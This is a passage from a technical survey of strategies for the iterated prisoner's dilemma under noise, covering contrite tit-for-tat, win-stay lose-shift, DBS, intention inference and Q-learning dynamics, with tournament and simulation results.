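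An always-defector gains very little from contrition, because it regains good standing only when it cooperates by accident. In the 5/3/1/0 game with execution errors in 5% of moves, a contrite player earns 1.10 a round against an always-defector, which earns 1.33. Both payoffs are the same when tit-for-tat plays the defector. Two contrite players earn 2.90 each, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players and 2.84 for two generous players who forgive as often as they safely can. Contrite players entering a population of always-defectors do better than the defectors once they make up about 3% of the population, compared with about 5% for tit-for-tat players.

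### Win-stay lose-shift

A player using win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, and it needs to know only those two moves.

After the slip in round 2, A has earned 5 and keeps defecting, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both earn 1 in round 3, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4. The rule also repairs misreadings. If A misreads B's cooperation as a defection, A defects in the next round, and from then on the moves are the same as after a slip.

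However, A loses nothing by slipping. It earns 5 and 1 in rounds 2 and 3, the same total as if it had cooperated twice, while B earns 0 and 1. A partner could therefore defect on purpose. A player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift earns T and P in alternate rounds, and Wu and Axelrod show that this beats steady cooperation when T + wP is greater than R + wR, where w is the chance of another round. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, that is true for any w below 1.

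With a 5% error rate, a win-stay lose-shift player earns 0.68 a round against an always-defector, which earns 2.93. The defector would earn only 2.78 if it switched to win-stay lose-shift. With these payoffs, always-defectors do better than win-stay lose-shift players in any mix of the two.

One advantage of win-stay lose-shift over generosity is that unconditional cooperators do badly against it. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Among generous players, unconditional cooperators can spread, and defectors can then invade.

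In *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, Kraines and Kraines (1995) studied a wider family of Pavlov strategies, which learn from their payoffs with some randomness. These strategies reached mutual cooperation with many kinds of partner, though some partners could partly exploit them. In a population of only Pavlov strategies, newcomers that learned much faster than the rest tended to overreact and could not invade.

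### Tournament and evolutionary results

Wu and Axelrod compared generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift in the same setting. They took the 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament, whose designers had not planned for noise, and reversed 1% of all intended moves. Matches averaged 151 moves. They also ran an ecological simulation, in which successful rules gained population share but no new rules appeared. Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* reprints the paper.

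| Rule | Score against the 63 entries | Ecological simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 10%) | Above all 63 | Early success, then decline |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Above all but 5 | 97% of the population after 2,000 generations |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Below 55 | Under one in a million by generation 100 |
| Win-stay lose-shift with 10% generosity | Below 48 | Under one in a million by generation 100 |

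Most of the entries could not repair their own errors. Generosity did best at first because a generous player can end a feud that such a partner starts, which a contrite player can't do. As the entries that handled noise badly died out, more of the remaining players repaired their own errors. Contrite players then had little need to forgive their partners, and they avoided the risk of exploitation that generosity brings.

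The noise level made less difference. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both did well throughout when Wu and Axelrod varied it from 0.1% to 10%, with generosity slightly ahead at low levels and contrition slightly ahead above 1%. The tournament included only execution errors, so it did not test contrition against the kind of error it handles worst.

Win-stay lose-shift did poorly in the tournament, whereas Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported its unexpected success in long evolutionary simulations. Those simulations applied mutation and selection to probabilistic strategies that depended only on the previous round. In the tournament, win-stay lose-shift played against a fixed set of human-written rules, many of them longer and more elaborate, and it declined too quickly to benefit from playing copies of itself.

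Simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues show that payoffs also matter. In each simulation, random new strategies, including ones that used standing, entered a population of always-defectors. Execution errors affected 0.1% of moves, and R, P and S had their usual values of 3, 1 and 0. The temptation payoff T was 5.5 in 100 simulations and 3.5 in another 100.

With T at 5.5, contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it prevailed in 79 runs. The other 21 ended with Remorse, a stricter rule under which a player cooperates only after mutual cooperation or when it is in bad standing. Win-stay lose-shift won none. With T at 3.5, contrite variants won 71 runs and win-stay lose-shift variants won 20. The remaining nine ended with a rule whose users alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Win-stay lose-shift succeeded only where a cheat lost more from one round of mutual defection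 than it had gained by cheating. Boerlijst and colleagues also conclude that contrite tit-for-tat can't persist once players make perception errors.

Two rules that each repair errors when both players use the same rule may fail when paired with each other. Boerlijst and colleagues' payoff formula gives a contrite player and a win-stay lose-shift player 2.33 points a round each in the 5/3/1/0 game, even when errors are very rare. After the win-stay lose-shift player defects by mistake, it returns to cooperation while the contrite player is still punishing it. It earns 0 and switches back to defection just as the contrite player starts cooperating again. The pair repeats this three-round cycle until another error ends it.

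### Punishing for a set time

A longer punishment can stop deliberate cheating. If a defection leads to n rounds of mutual defection, the defector gains T − R once and loses R − P in each of those n rounds. In the 5/3/1/0 game, both amounts are 2, so one round of punishment only cancels the gain and two rounds outweigh it.

Boerlijst and colleagues describe a rule of this kind called Prudent Pavlov. It works like win-stay lose-shift, except that players resume cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Each player privately marks its own defections to track whether one or two rounds have passed. A player who cheats earns 5, 1 and 1 over three rounds instead of 3, 3 and 3, so cheating lowers its expected total if the chance of another round is above about 62%. The rule also repairs misreadings, because the players don't have to agree on who was at fault.

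An always-defector can exploit a Prudent Pavlov player in one round in three, compared with one in two for win-stay lose-shift. But a mistake between two Prudent Pavlov players leads to one more round of mutual defection than it would between two win-stay lose-shift players.

*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) applies limited punishment to games with a deadline. In a revision game, players choose actions in advance and get chances to change them at random times, but only the actions in place at the deadline earn payoffs. Online auctions with a fixed closing time are one example.

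A limited-retaliation strategy combines a cooperative plan, which gives an action for every amount of time remaining, with a number k between 0 and 1, which sets the length of punishment. If either player departs from the plan with time t left, both defect at every chance to revise their action during the next kt, then return to the plan whatever happened in between. With k = 0.3, a deviation ten minutes before the deadline leads to three minutes of defection, and one a minute before it leads to 18 seconds.

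The value of k must be large enough to deter cheating but small enough to limit the harm from accidents. Hao and colleagues derive the condition under which neither player gains by deviating at any point in the game. The best plans they find begin with full cooperation and become less cooperative as the deadline approaches, when little time is left for punishment.

They also simulated these strategies in revision versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. They report that limited retaliation was more robust than grim trigger, the only other strategy known for revision games. Grim trigger is easy to outperform at coping with errors, because a single mistake ends cooperation until the deadline.

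The rule handles an execution error well because both players see it and start the punishment together. A misreading is harder to repair. If A wrongly thinks B has deviated, A starts punishing alone, and B treats that as a new deviation. B's punishment can then continue after A has returned to the plan, which may lead A to start another. Against an always-defector, a player using the rule returns to the plan after every punishment and must start punishing again at the next chance to revise.

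### Forgiver and games with turns

Whether these repairs work can depend on whether players move simultaneously or alternately. Neill shows that two win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly from an error in the simultaneous game but fall into a repeating six-move cycle in the alternating one. Firm But Fair is a rule that defects only after the player has cooperated and the partner has defected. Two players using it recover from an error in the alternating game but take turns defecting in the simultaneous one.

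Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a similar rule. A Forgiver player cooperates as long as its partner does. It answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again even if the partner has defected a second time.

Suppose A moves first in each round and defects by accident. B responds with one defection. Players in this model don't notice their own slips, so A mistakes B's punishment for a new offence and defects once in the next round. B has finished punishing by then, so it cooperates, and A cooperates on its next move. The three rounds are D*D, DC and CC. The moves from B's punishment onwards would be the same if A had cooperated and B had misread the move, so Forgiver repairs both kinds of error.

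An always-defector receives cooperation from a Forgiver player about half the time. In the donation game, Zagorsky and colleagues found that a population of Forgiver players can keep out always-defectors only if

b/c > (2 + e − e²)/(1 − 2e).

Cooperation must therefore be worth slightly more than twice its cost when errors are rare, and about 2.28 times its cost when players make errors in 5% of moves.

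They then let all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states compete from 10,000 random starting mixtures, with a 5% error rate and 100 moves per player in each match. The table gives the share of starting mixtures that led to each outcome.

| b/c | Mixture led by Forgiver | Grim trigger | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
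| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

At b/c = 3, Forgiver made up 82.6% of the mixture. The rest included tit-for-tat, several rules that end up always cooperating, and a few win-stay lose-shift players. The rules that always cooperate could enter because they do well among Forgiver players, but win-stay lose-shift players exploited them and kept their numbers down. When Zagorsky and colleagues added mutation, the mixture and grim trigger both remained stable, while always-defect gave way to grim trigger.

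Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 26 strategies, and players who don't notice their own mistakes could not use it. When Boerlijst and colleagues simulated the alternating game with players who do notice their own mistakes, every run ended with contrite tit-for-tat or similar rules. Forgiver's success therefore applies most clearly to players who can't tell when they have made a mistake.

### Combining tit-for-tat with its opposite

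In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) looked for a rule that repairs errors in the simultaneous game without using standings. The rule had to restore cooperation with a copy of itself, earn more than an unconditional cooperator when the two meet, and never let a partner exploit it repeatedly. No deterministic rule based on just the previous round meets all three requirements. Of the 65,536 based on the previous two rounds, four do, and they differ only in how they respond when both players err at once. Yi and colleagues chose the one that also recovers from that situation.

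A player using this strategy plays tit-for-tat until it makes a mistake, then switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of its partner's last move. It returns to tit-for-tat once both have cooperated, or once the partner has defected twice in a row while the player cooperated.

B cooperated in round 2, when A slipped, so A defects again in round 3 while B retaliates for the slip. In round 4, A does the opposite of B's defection and cooperates, while B punishes A's second defection. In round 5, A cooperates again and B copies A's cooperation from round 4.

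A could recover faster by cooperating in round 3, as a contrite player does. But a player that remembers two rounds would then see that A defected and then cooperated, while B cooperated and then defected. B could produce the same history by deliberately defecting every other round, so it could exploit a player who forgave after that history. The second defection in round 3 avoids this, because A reaches the resulting history only through its own mistake. A partner can't trigger the recovery on purpose, even if it knows the rule.

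Against an always-defector, the player defects just as a tit-for-tat player would, except that each accidental cooperation leads to one more cooperative move. After a slip against an unconditional cooperator, the player keeps defecting, which prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading. When the partner uses ordinary tit-for-tat, the rule, like contrition, repairs only the player's own slips. Misreadings can leave two players who both use the rule in a feud until another slip ends it, so Yi and colleagues claim resilience only for cases where misreadings are much rarer than slips.

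In their evolutionary simulation, the rule competed with the 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, with b twice c and errors in 1% of moves. It took over almost the entire population from 99.3% of the 4,854 starting mixtures. The simulation didn't include generous or contrite tit-for-tat, so it doesn't show which of the three would win.

The final table shows how long two players using the same rule take to recover from a single slip, counted from the round of the slip to the next round in which both cooperate.

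| Rule | Information needed | Rounds to recovery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Both standings, including the player's own slips | 2 | Misreadings start feuds |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Both players' last moves | 2 | An always-defector exploits it every other round |
| Prudent Pavlov | Both last moves and a mark on the player's own defections | 3 | An always-defector exploits it every third round |
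| Limited retaliation (revision games) | The plan, the time left and any deviation | Set by k | Players may disagree about when punishment began |
| Forgiver (alternating game) | The partner's last move and whether the player has just punished | 2 | An always-defector receives cooperation about half the time |
| Tit-for-tat with anti-tit-for-tat | Both players' last two moves | 3 | Feuds after misreadings last until another slip |

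## Inferring whether a defection was an accident

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a fixed share of defections regardless of who commits them, and contrite tit-for-tat uses the players' standing to decide whether to retaliate. A player can also use its partner's past behaviour to estimate whether a particular defection was deliberate, and forgive only the likely accidents. In principle, this lets it be very forgiving towards a reliable partner but not towards a defector.

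### What the last moves leave out

Many learning agents can't tell whether a defection was an accident because they record only the moves that were executed, not the moves that were intended, and they often record very few of them. A Q-learner often treats the last pair of moves as its whole situation. If it cooperated and its partner defected, the situation is CD, whether the partner slipped after a hundred rounds of cooperation or has defected all along. The agent has one set of estimates for CD, so it has to respond to both partners in the same way. It can learn how often cooperation follows CD, but that figure averages over accidents and deliberate defections, so it can't separate them any better than a fixed rate of generosity can.

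With some partners, an agent doesn't need to know whether a defection was an accident. Tit-for-tat responds to the moves players actually make, so an agent can predict it from the last round alone. The distinction matters when the same last round could come from a partner that slipped or from one that has given up on cooperation, because those two will play differently from then on.

### Symbolic noise detection

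In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) presented DBS (Derived Belief Strategy), a program that spots likely accidents by learning its partner's habits, a method they call symbolic noise detection.

DBS models its partner with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, that give the chance that the partner cooperates next. The rules initially describe a tit-for-tat player. If the partner then responds to the same outcome in the same way several times in a row (three times in Au and Nau's illustration), DBS treats that response as fixed. For less regular responses, it estimates the chance of cooperation with an average that gives recent rounds more weight.

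When the partner breaks a habit, DBS keeps assuming the habit holds and counts violations. A single move that fits the habit resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds a threshold, which was 4 in the best version, DBS treats the partner as changed and starts relearning its habits. DBS chooses its own moves by finding the plan that would earn the most over the next 60 rounds if the partner kept to the habits it currently assumes.

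Suppose a tit-for-tat partner has cooperated for many rounds and then defects by accident. DBS still expects the partner to return cooperation, so it cooperates rather than retaliating. The partner copies that move, and both are cooperating again one round after the accident. DBS has lost 3 points.

The method also handles cases where noise flips DBS's own move, even though no player in this setting learns when that happens. If noise turns DBS's cooperation into defection, tit-for-tat retaliates. DBS records its own move as cooperation, so it treats the retaliation as a departure from tit-for-tat's usual behavior and ignores it. The effect resembles contrition, but DBS doesn't have to know that it defected.

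A simple average of past behaviour can fail when errors cluster, because a cluster can shift a recent average far enough to end cooperation. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), a fuller account of the program, Au and Nau calculate that with a 10% error rate over 200 rounds, a player has an 84% chance of making errors in two consecutive rounds at some point, and a 16% chance of making three in a row. In the same competition, they also entered a program that relied on averages plus a forgiveness rule. It finished around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two.

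The competition was the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, which had 165 programs, a 10% error rate and matches of 200 rounds. The best version of DBS came third with an average of 408.0 points a match, while tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The two programs ahead of DBS each led a team whose 19 other entries lowered their own scores to raise the leader's. All nine versions of DBS finished in the top 25, so the exact settings mattered little.

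The next table shows how often each outcome occurred in matches against the 105 programs that were not on such teams. The points in the last column follow from the percentages and the 5/3/1/0 payoffs.

| Program | Both cooperated | Only this program cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Both defected | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |
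| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| DBS | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |

DBS reached mutual cooperation about as often as the lenient tit-for-two-tats, but its partners took advantage of it less often. The mix of programs somewhat favored DBS, because Au and Nau had entered 20 of the 165 themselves and most versions of DBS cooperated with one another.

DBS did well in one later study of noisy tournaments and poorly in another. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times with 5% errors. DBS ranked first, ahead of strategies that an optimisation program had trained for noisy play. Without errors it ranked 12th, behind 11 trained strategies. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) found that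 DBS ranked highly only in tournaments without noise. The study assembled more than 11,000 noisy tournaments at random, with error rates from 0 to 100%. At rates above 50%, most moves are the opposite of what the strategy chose, so those tournaments provide little evidence about forgiveness. But DBS was also missing from the top 15 in the 5,661 tournaments with rates below 50%.

The most likely explanation is that those tournaments were still much noisier than Harper's, with error rates averaging about 25%, and some of their matches lasted only a few rounds. A perfectly regular partner shows the same response three times in a row 86% of the time when the error rate is 5%, but only 42% of the time when it is 25%, which makes it hard for DBS to find any habits to rely on.

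A partner can also exploit the waiting period. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defects without provocation. Each return to normal behaviour resets the count, so DBS treats these defections as noise.

After estimating how a partner behaves, a player must still decide how generously to respond. In *Inferring to C or not to C*, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) studied players who keep updating an estimate of a reactive partner's strategy. Players who acted less generously than they estimated their partner to be outperformed a wider range of reactive strategies. Acting more generously worked better when the benefit of cooperation was large relative to its cost.

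### Intentions as hidden states

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built an agent that models the game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the pair of moves the players intended, and the executed moves are noisy evidence about it. The agent knows the error rate in advance but not how its partner chooses moves, so it counts what the partner seems to have intended after each kind of round and turns the counts into probabilities.

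Let p be the probability, before the agent sees its partner's move, that the partner intends to cooperate. If the agent then observes a defection, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner meant to cooperate:

P(meant C | saw D) = ep / [ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)].

The numerator is the chance of an accidental defection, and the denominator adds the chance of a deliberate one carried out as intended. With e = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the result is 0.095/0.140, or 68%, so the defection was probably an accident. With p = 0.8 it is 31%. The two explanations are equally likely when p = 1 − e, which is 0.9 here, so an agent that judges each defection separately should forgive only if p is greater than that. The agent needs more trust in its partner when errors are rarer, and at an error rate of 1%, p would have to exceed 0.99.

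### How many defections to put down to noise

An agent can tolerate more if it looks at several rounds together. Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for k defections in h rounds. Either the partner intended to cooperate in all h rounds, which has prior probability pʰ, and every defection was an error, or it intended to defect throughout and every cooperation was an error. The agent should accept the friendly explanation for up to k* defections, where

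k* = ⌊½ (h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − e)/e])⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The h/2 part reflects that if neither explanation had a head start, the agent would side with whichever move it saw more often. The other part raises or lowers the limit according to how much the agent trusted its partner beforehand.

With e = 0.1, h = 5 and p = 0.95, the chance of five friendly intentions in a row is 0.95⁵ = 0.774, or odds of 3.42 to 1. The logarithm of 3.42 is 1.23 and the logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is 2.20, so k* is (5 + 1.23/2.20)/2 = 2.78, rounded down to 2. The friendly explanation has a probability of 97% after two defections in five rounds and 28% after three.

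These figures are too favorable to the partner because the comparison leaves out partners who defect deliberately in only some of the five rounds. If each intention is independently friendly with probability 0.95, the chance that all five were friendly is only about 45% after two observed defections. An agent that allowed for occasional cheating would therefore tolerate one defection here instead of two. Mahadew and Shock consider this fuller test and argue that the two tests agree wherever cooperation survives, but their comparison lists the simpler test's limit as one defection at settings where their formula gives two.

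Lengthening the window h raises the number of tolerable defections, but it also lowers the chance that the partner stayed friendly throughout. At p = 0.95, that chance is 77% over five rounds and 60% over ten.

### The experiments

The agent chooses its moves by active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience. It scores each plan by the payoffs it expects plus how much the plan would reveal about the partner's intentions and rules. Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with one that used the same method but treated executed moves as the state. Each played against a copy of itself, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift for 5,000 rounds, with 30 random seeds and error rates from 0 to 0.25.

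They report that the intention-inferring agent had a consistent advantage against tit-for-tat, but that the advantage disappeared at an error rate of 0.25. Their shorter runs for choosing settings (1,000 rounds, five repetitions) suggest that the advantage was small. The table gives the share of rounds in which both players cooperated in those runs, using the settings they selected. The top row is the highest share that two copies could achieve by always intending to cooperate.

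| Error rate | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players who always mean to cooperate | 100% | 90% | 81% | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Two intention-inferring agents | 92% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 13% | 14% |
| Two executed-move agents | 92% | 64% | 57% | 46% | 33% | 15% |
| Intention-inferring agent with tit-for-tat | 95% | 82% | 63% | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Executed-move agent with tit-for-tat | 96% | 80% | 57% | 38% | 21% | 20% |

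At 10% errors, both agents earned 2.57 points a round against tit-for-tat. Always cooperating would have earned 2.64, and no other strategy earns more at error rates up to about 22%. An agent can therefore play well against tit-for-tat without judging intentions. It only has to learn that cooperating earns the most, and the intention-inferring agent seems to learn this sooner. In the main runs at 10% errors, it explored for about 25 rounds and then settled into cooperating, while the other agent moved towards cooperation slowly.

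Cooperation depended heavily on that exploration. When Mahadew and Shock removed the credit for gaining information, neither agent reached more than 20% mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in noisy games. With the credit, the intention-inferring agent had reached 70% at a 10% error rate.

With any noise, both agents learned to defect constantly against win-stay lose-shift, which is vulnerable to that strategy. The executed-move agent scored slightly higher because the other agent trusted its partner and so took longer to switch to constant defection.

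In the Stag Hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. The two kinds of agent did about equally well in this game, since neither had much reason to work out whether a defection was intentional.

### How two careful agents turn hostile

Two intention-inferring agents cooperated well at low error rates, but their cooperation dropped abruptly at higher ones. In the main runs, both cooperated in 80% of rounds at a 5% error rate, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. Cooperation between the executed-move agents declined gradually, and they did better at 15%.

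The breakdown starts with a few errors close together. Suppose A means to cooperate but defects by accident twice within a few rounds, and B's confidence in A falls below the level at which B forgives. B then defects on purpose. A correctly infers that B's defections are deliberate and retaliates. B takes the retaliation as confirmation of its suspicion, although A was trying to cooperate when B first began to doubt it.

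Once cooperation breaks down, the agents also become less forgiving. At a 10% error rate, an agent forgives a single defection only if it already put the chance that its partner would intend to cooperate above 90%. Mahadew and Shock measured the agents' learned estimates of this chance after 500 rounds. The estimate was 91% after mutual cooperation, just enough to forgive, but 81% after mutual defection and 62% after a round in which the agent alone had defected. Each hostile episode also enters the counts behind these estimates, which lowers them for later rounds. At a 15% error rate, even the estimate after mutual cooperation was 76%, below the 85% needed to forgive.

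Both agents can reason correctly throughout and still end up in a retaliation spiral. By the formula for five rounds, they could attribute two defections to noise at all three error rates, and they could still tell a consistently friendly partner from a consistently hostile one. But their partners really had begun to defect more. Tit-for-tat stops the spiral because it keeps no estimate of its partner that could worsen. It returns to cooperation as soon as the agent cooperates, and the agent's estimates recover.

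Mahadew and Shock place the breakdown at the error rate where p⁵ falls below one half. Their measured values of p⁵ were 79%, 61% and 26%, close to the cooperation rates. They caution that three points can't establish the relationship. The values also come from the same runs as the cooperation rates, after 500 rounds of play, so a low p may be as much a result of the breakdown as its cause.

The agents' starting beliefs made a large difference. Agents that began by expecting reciprocity both cooperated in 80% of rounds at a 10% error rate and 71% at 15%. Agents that always intended to cooperate would reach at most 81% and 72%, so these agents hardly ever fell into cycles of retaliation. At the 15% error rate, agents that began with no expectation managed only 26%, and those that expected defection managed 14%. But none of the partners in these experiments defected unconditionally or cheated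 occasionally, so it is unclear whether agents that almost always intended to cooperate with each other could still retaliate or had become easy to exploit.

How often the agents revised their estimates also affected cooperation. In the shorter runs with a 5% error rate, agents that revised every 50 rounds cooperated with each other 82% of the time, compared with 16% for agents that revised every 5 rounds. Frequent revision lets a brief run of errors change an agent's behaviour before later rounds can correct the estimate.

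### Assuming a known error rate

Mahadew and Shock gave the true error rate to the intention-inferring agent but not to the executed-move agent, so part of any advantage may come from knowing the rate. They note that an executed-move agent whose starting beliefs reflect the noise recovers much of the advantage, but its learning is then biased.

An agent that assumes the wrong error rate can badly misjudge its partner. Suppose errors occur in 10% of moves but the agent assumes 2%. If its prior probability that the partner intends to cooperate is 0.95, then after a defection it lowers that probability to 28%, instead of the correct 68%, and retaliates against what was probably an accident. An agent that assumes too high a rate will excuse deliberate defections.

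An agent can't tell accidental defections from deliberate ones just by counting them. A partner that defects in 10% of rounds after mutual cooperation may always intend to cooperate but slip 10% of the time, or it may slip 2% of the time and cheat on purpose in about 8% of rounds. An agent that can see when its own moves come out wrong could use them to estimate its partner's error rate, but only if both are equally prone to error. Mahadew and Shock suggest that future agents infer the error rate and the partner's intentions together. Such an agent would still need evidence beyond the number of defections, because a partner that knows how much noise to expect can disguise its cheating as noise.

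## Exploration noise and learning rates during training

Learning agents add their own noise to a game when they explore. A partner can't distinguish exploratory moves from mistakes or cheating. Their effect on cooperation depends on the exploration rate ε and the learning rate α. Some studies find that learners need high values of both to begin cooperating, while others find that high values prevent cooperation.

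### What learners do without help

Selfish learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin cite empirical studies going back to 1996 in which learning agents often failed to reach cooperation. They also cite proofs for the simplest gradient learners, whose strategy is a single probability of cooperating. Under certain gradient methods, two such learners either converge on always defecting or earn the same average payoffs as if they had. When Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 pairs that adjusted both p and q, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation and the other 1.1% stayed close to full cooperation.

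Q-learners do a little better when the cost of cooperating is low relative to the benefit. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) paired Q-learners that remembered only one move from the last round, in a donation game where the benefit always exceeded the cost by 1. If both agents remembered their own last move, mutual cooperation was stable when the benefit was at least about 5.5 times the cost. Below about 4.1 times, only mutual defection was stable. If both remembered their partner's last move, the only information tit-for-tat uses, cooperation was unstable even at low costs and gave way to mutual defection as the cost rose.

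Most of this is plain defection, not retaliation. An agent with a single probability of cooperating, or one that remembers only its own moves, can't retaliate because it can't respond to a partner's defection. Gradient learners with separate probabilities of cooperating after a partner cooperates (p) and after a partner defects (q) could retaliate, but at always-defect both probabilities are close to zero, so these agents no longer respond to what their partner does.

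*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two copies of a Q-learner remember both players' last moves, only three strategies are consistent with the values they produce: always-defect, win-stay lose-shift, and the version of grim trigger that looks back one round. Tit-for-tat is not among them, so two copies that have finished learning won't be in a tit-for-tat feud. If they defect in nearly every round, they may have learned either always-defect or grim trigger. A researcher can tell which by checking whether the agents value cooperating more than defecting after mutual cooperation, since of the two, only grim trigger players do.

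### How experiments end defection and cooperation

In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) studied Q-learners with no memory of past moves. Each agent keeps one value for cooperating and one for defecting, and normally picks the action with the higher value. The game's payoffs are T=2.5, R=2, P=1 and S=−0.5. Compte expresses the agents' values as averages per round, so permanent mutual defection is worth 1.

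Suppose both agents value defection at 1 and cooperation at 0.95, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95. If only A tries cooperating, it earns −0.5 and lowers its value for cooperating to 0.94. B earns 2.5 and raises its value for defecting to 1.04. Both agents now prefer defection more strongly.

If both agents experiment in the same round, each earns 2 and raises its value for cooperating to 1.00, equal to its value for defecting. A second joint experiment soon afterwards would make both prefer cooperation. At α = 0.1, one joint experiment raises the value only to 0.96, and the agents would need seven in a row to prefer cooperation.

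Two defecting agents rarely try cooperation in the same round. With probability ε, each agent explores by picking one of its two moves at random, so it departs from its preferred move with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, both try cooperation together once in 400 rounds, while one tries it alone about once in 11. A pair can therefore escape mutual defection only if it explores often and learns a lot from each round of mutual cooperation.

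The same settings make cooperation fragile. Suppose both agents have come to value cooperation at 1.50 and defection at 1.45, again with α = 0.5. A then tries defecting and earns 2.5, which raises its value for defection to 1.50. B earns −0.5 and lowers its value for cooperation to 1.45. After this single defection, neither agent prefers cooperation to defection.

A disorganised period often follows, in which each agent switches between cooperating and defecting. Mutual defection can then restore cooperation, because it yields a smaller reward than the agents have come to expect from defecting. Each round of mutual defection lowers the value they assign to defecting, and both may return to cooperating at the same time. But if the disorder lasts too long, all the values sink towards 1 and the pair is trapped again.

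Compte ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each combination of settings, always starting from defection. Each cell below gives the share of runs that escaped defection, then the share of rounds in which the agents cooperated.

| Learning rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 1% |
| α = 0.3 | 6%, 3% | 20%, 6% | 47%, 4% | 86%, 4% |
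| α = 0.5 | 27%, 11% | 92%, 16% | 100%, 10% | 100%, 7% |

At α = 0.5, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 made escape certain but more than halved the time spent cooperating. Cooperation peaked at 18% across all settings, with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.075.

A single learner can fall into the same trap with a fixed partner. Compte paired a Q-learner with a program resembling a slow, forgiving tit-for-tat. When the program was cooperating, it had a 1% chance of switching to defection after the learner cooperated and a 5% chance after the learner defected. When it was defecting, it had a 5% chance of returning to cooperation, but only after the learner cooperated. With payoffs of 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5, always cooperating would have earned an average of 1.75 a round. The Q-learner averaged between 1.07 and 1.26 across twelve combinations of α and ε. It did not track whether the program was currently cooperating,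 and it usually stopped cooperating before the program started again.

Biasing an agent's choice towards cooperation raised its payoff. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, unbiased pairs earned about 1.16 a round, while an agent that cooperated whenever cooperation's value came within 0.04 of defection's earned 1.45 against an unbiased partner. A much larger bias would be risky, because an unbiased partner would eventually learn that it could defect without losing the agent's cooperation.

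### Cycles that look like retaliation

Agents without memory can also go through long cycles of cooperation and defection. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies a game in which two players each have two dollars and may put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Contributing therefore costs a player 2 − g and gives the partner g, which makes this a donation game with a fixed sum added to the payoffs. The agents started with optimistic values, higher than they could earn, and used α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

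While both agents cooperate, each occasionally tries defecting and finds that it earns a high reward. Eventually one of them comes to prefer defection. Its partner's returns from cooperating fall, so the partner soon switches too. Both then defect in most rounds and quickly learn that this earns a low reward. They rarely try cooperating, so their value for cooperation stays near the level it reached when both cooperated. Once the value for defection drops below that level, both return to cooperation and the cycle repeats. When g was large, the agents spent most of their time cooperating.

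The agents don't know what their partner did and react only to what their own moves have recently earned, although this pattern might look like punishment followed by forgiveness. Estimates of p and q could mislead a researcher because both agents cooperate during the same periods. Each will therefore cooperate more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, even if no single move has much influence on the next. A better test is to change one move and see whether the partner's next move changes.

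Banchio and Mantegazza derived a limit on the exploration rate ε for agents that have identical starting values and make very small, frequent updates. Cooperation can last only if ε is below 1 − √[(2 − g)/g]. In donation-game terms, this limit is 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.29 when b is twice c and 0.67 when b is nine times c. The agents always end up defecting above the limit, and some starting values still lead to defection below it.

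The cycles also depend on each agent updating only the value of the move it made. If an agent works out what the other move would have earned and updates both values at the same speed, its value for cooperation no longer lags behind, and it learns to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza call these equal rates within one agent "uniform learning rates", but Wolfe and Plotkin use the phrase for agents that all learn at the same speed.

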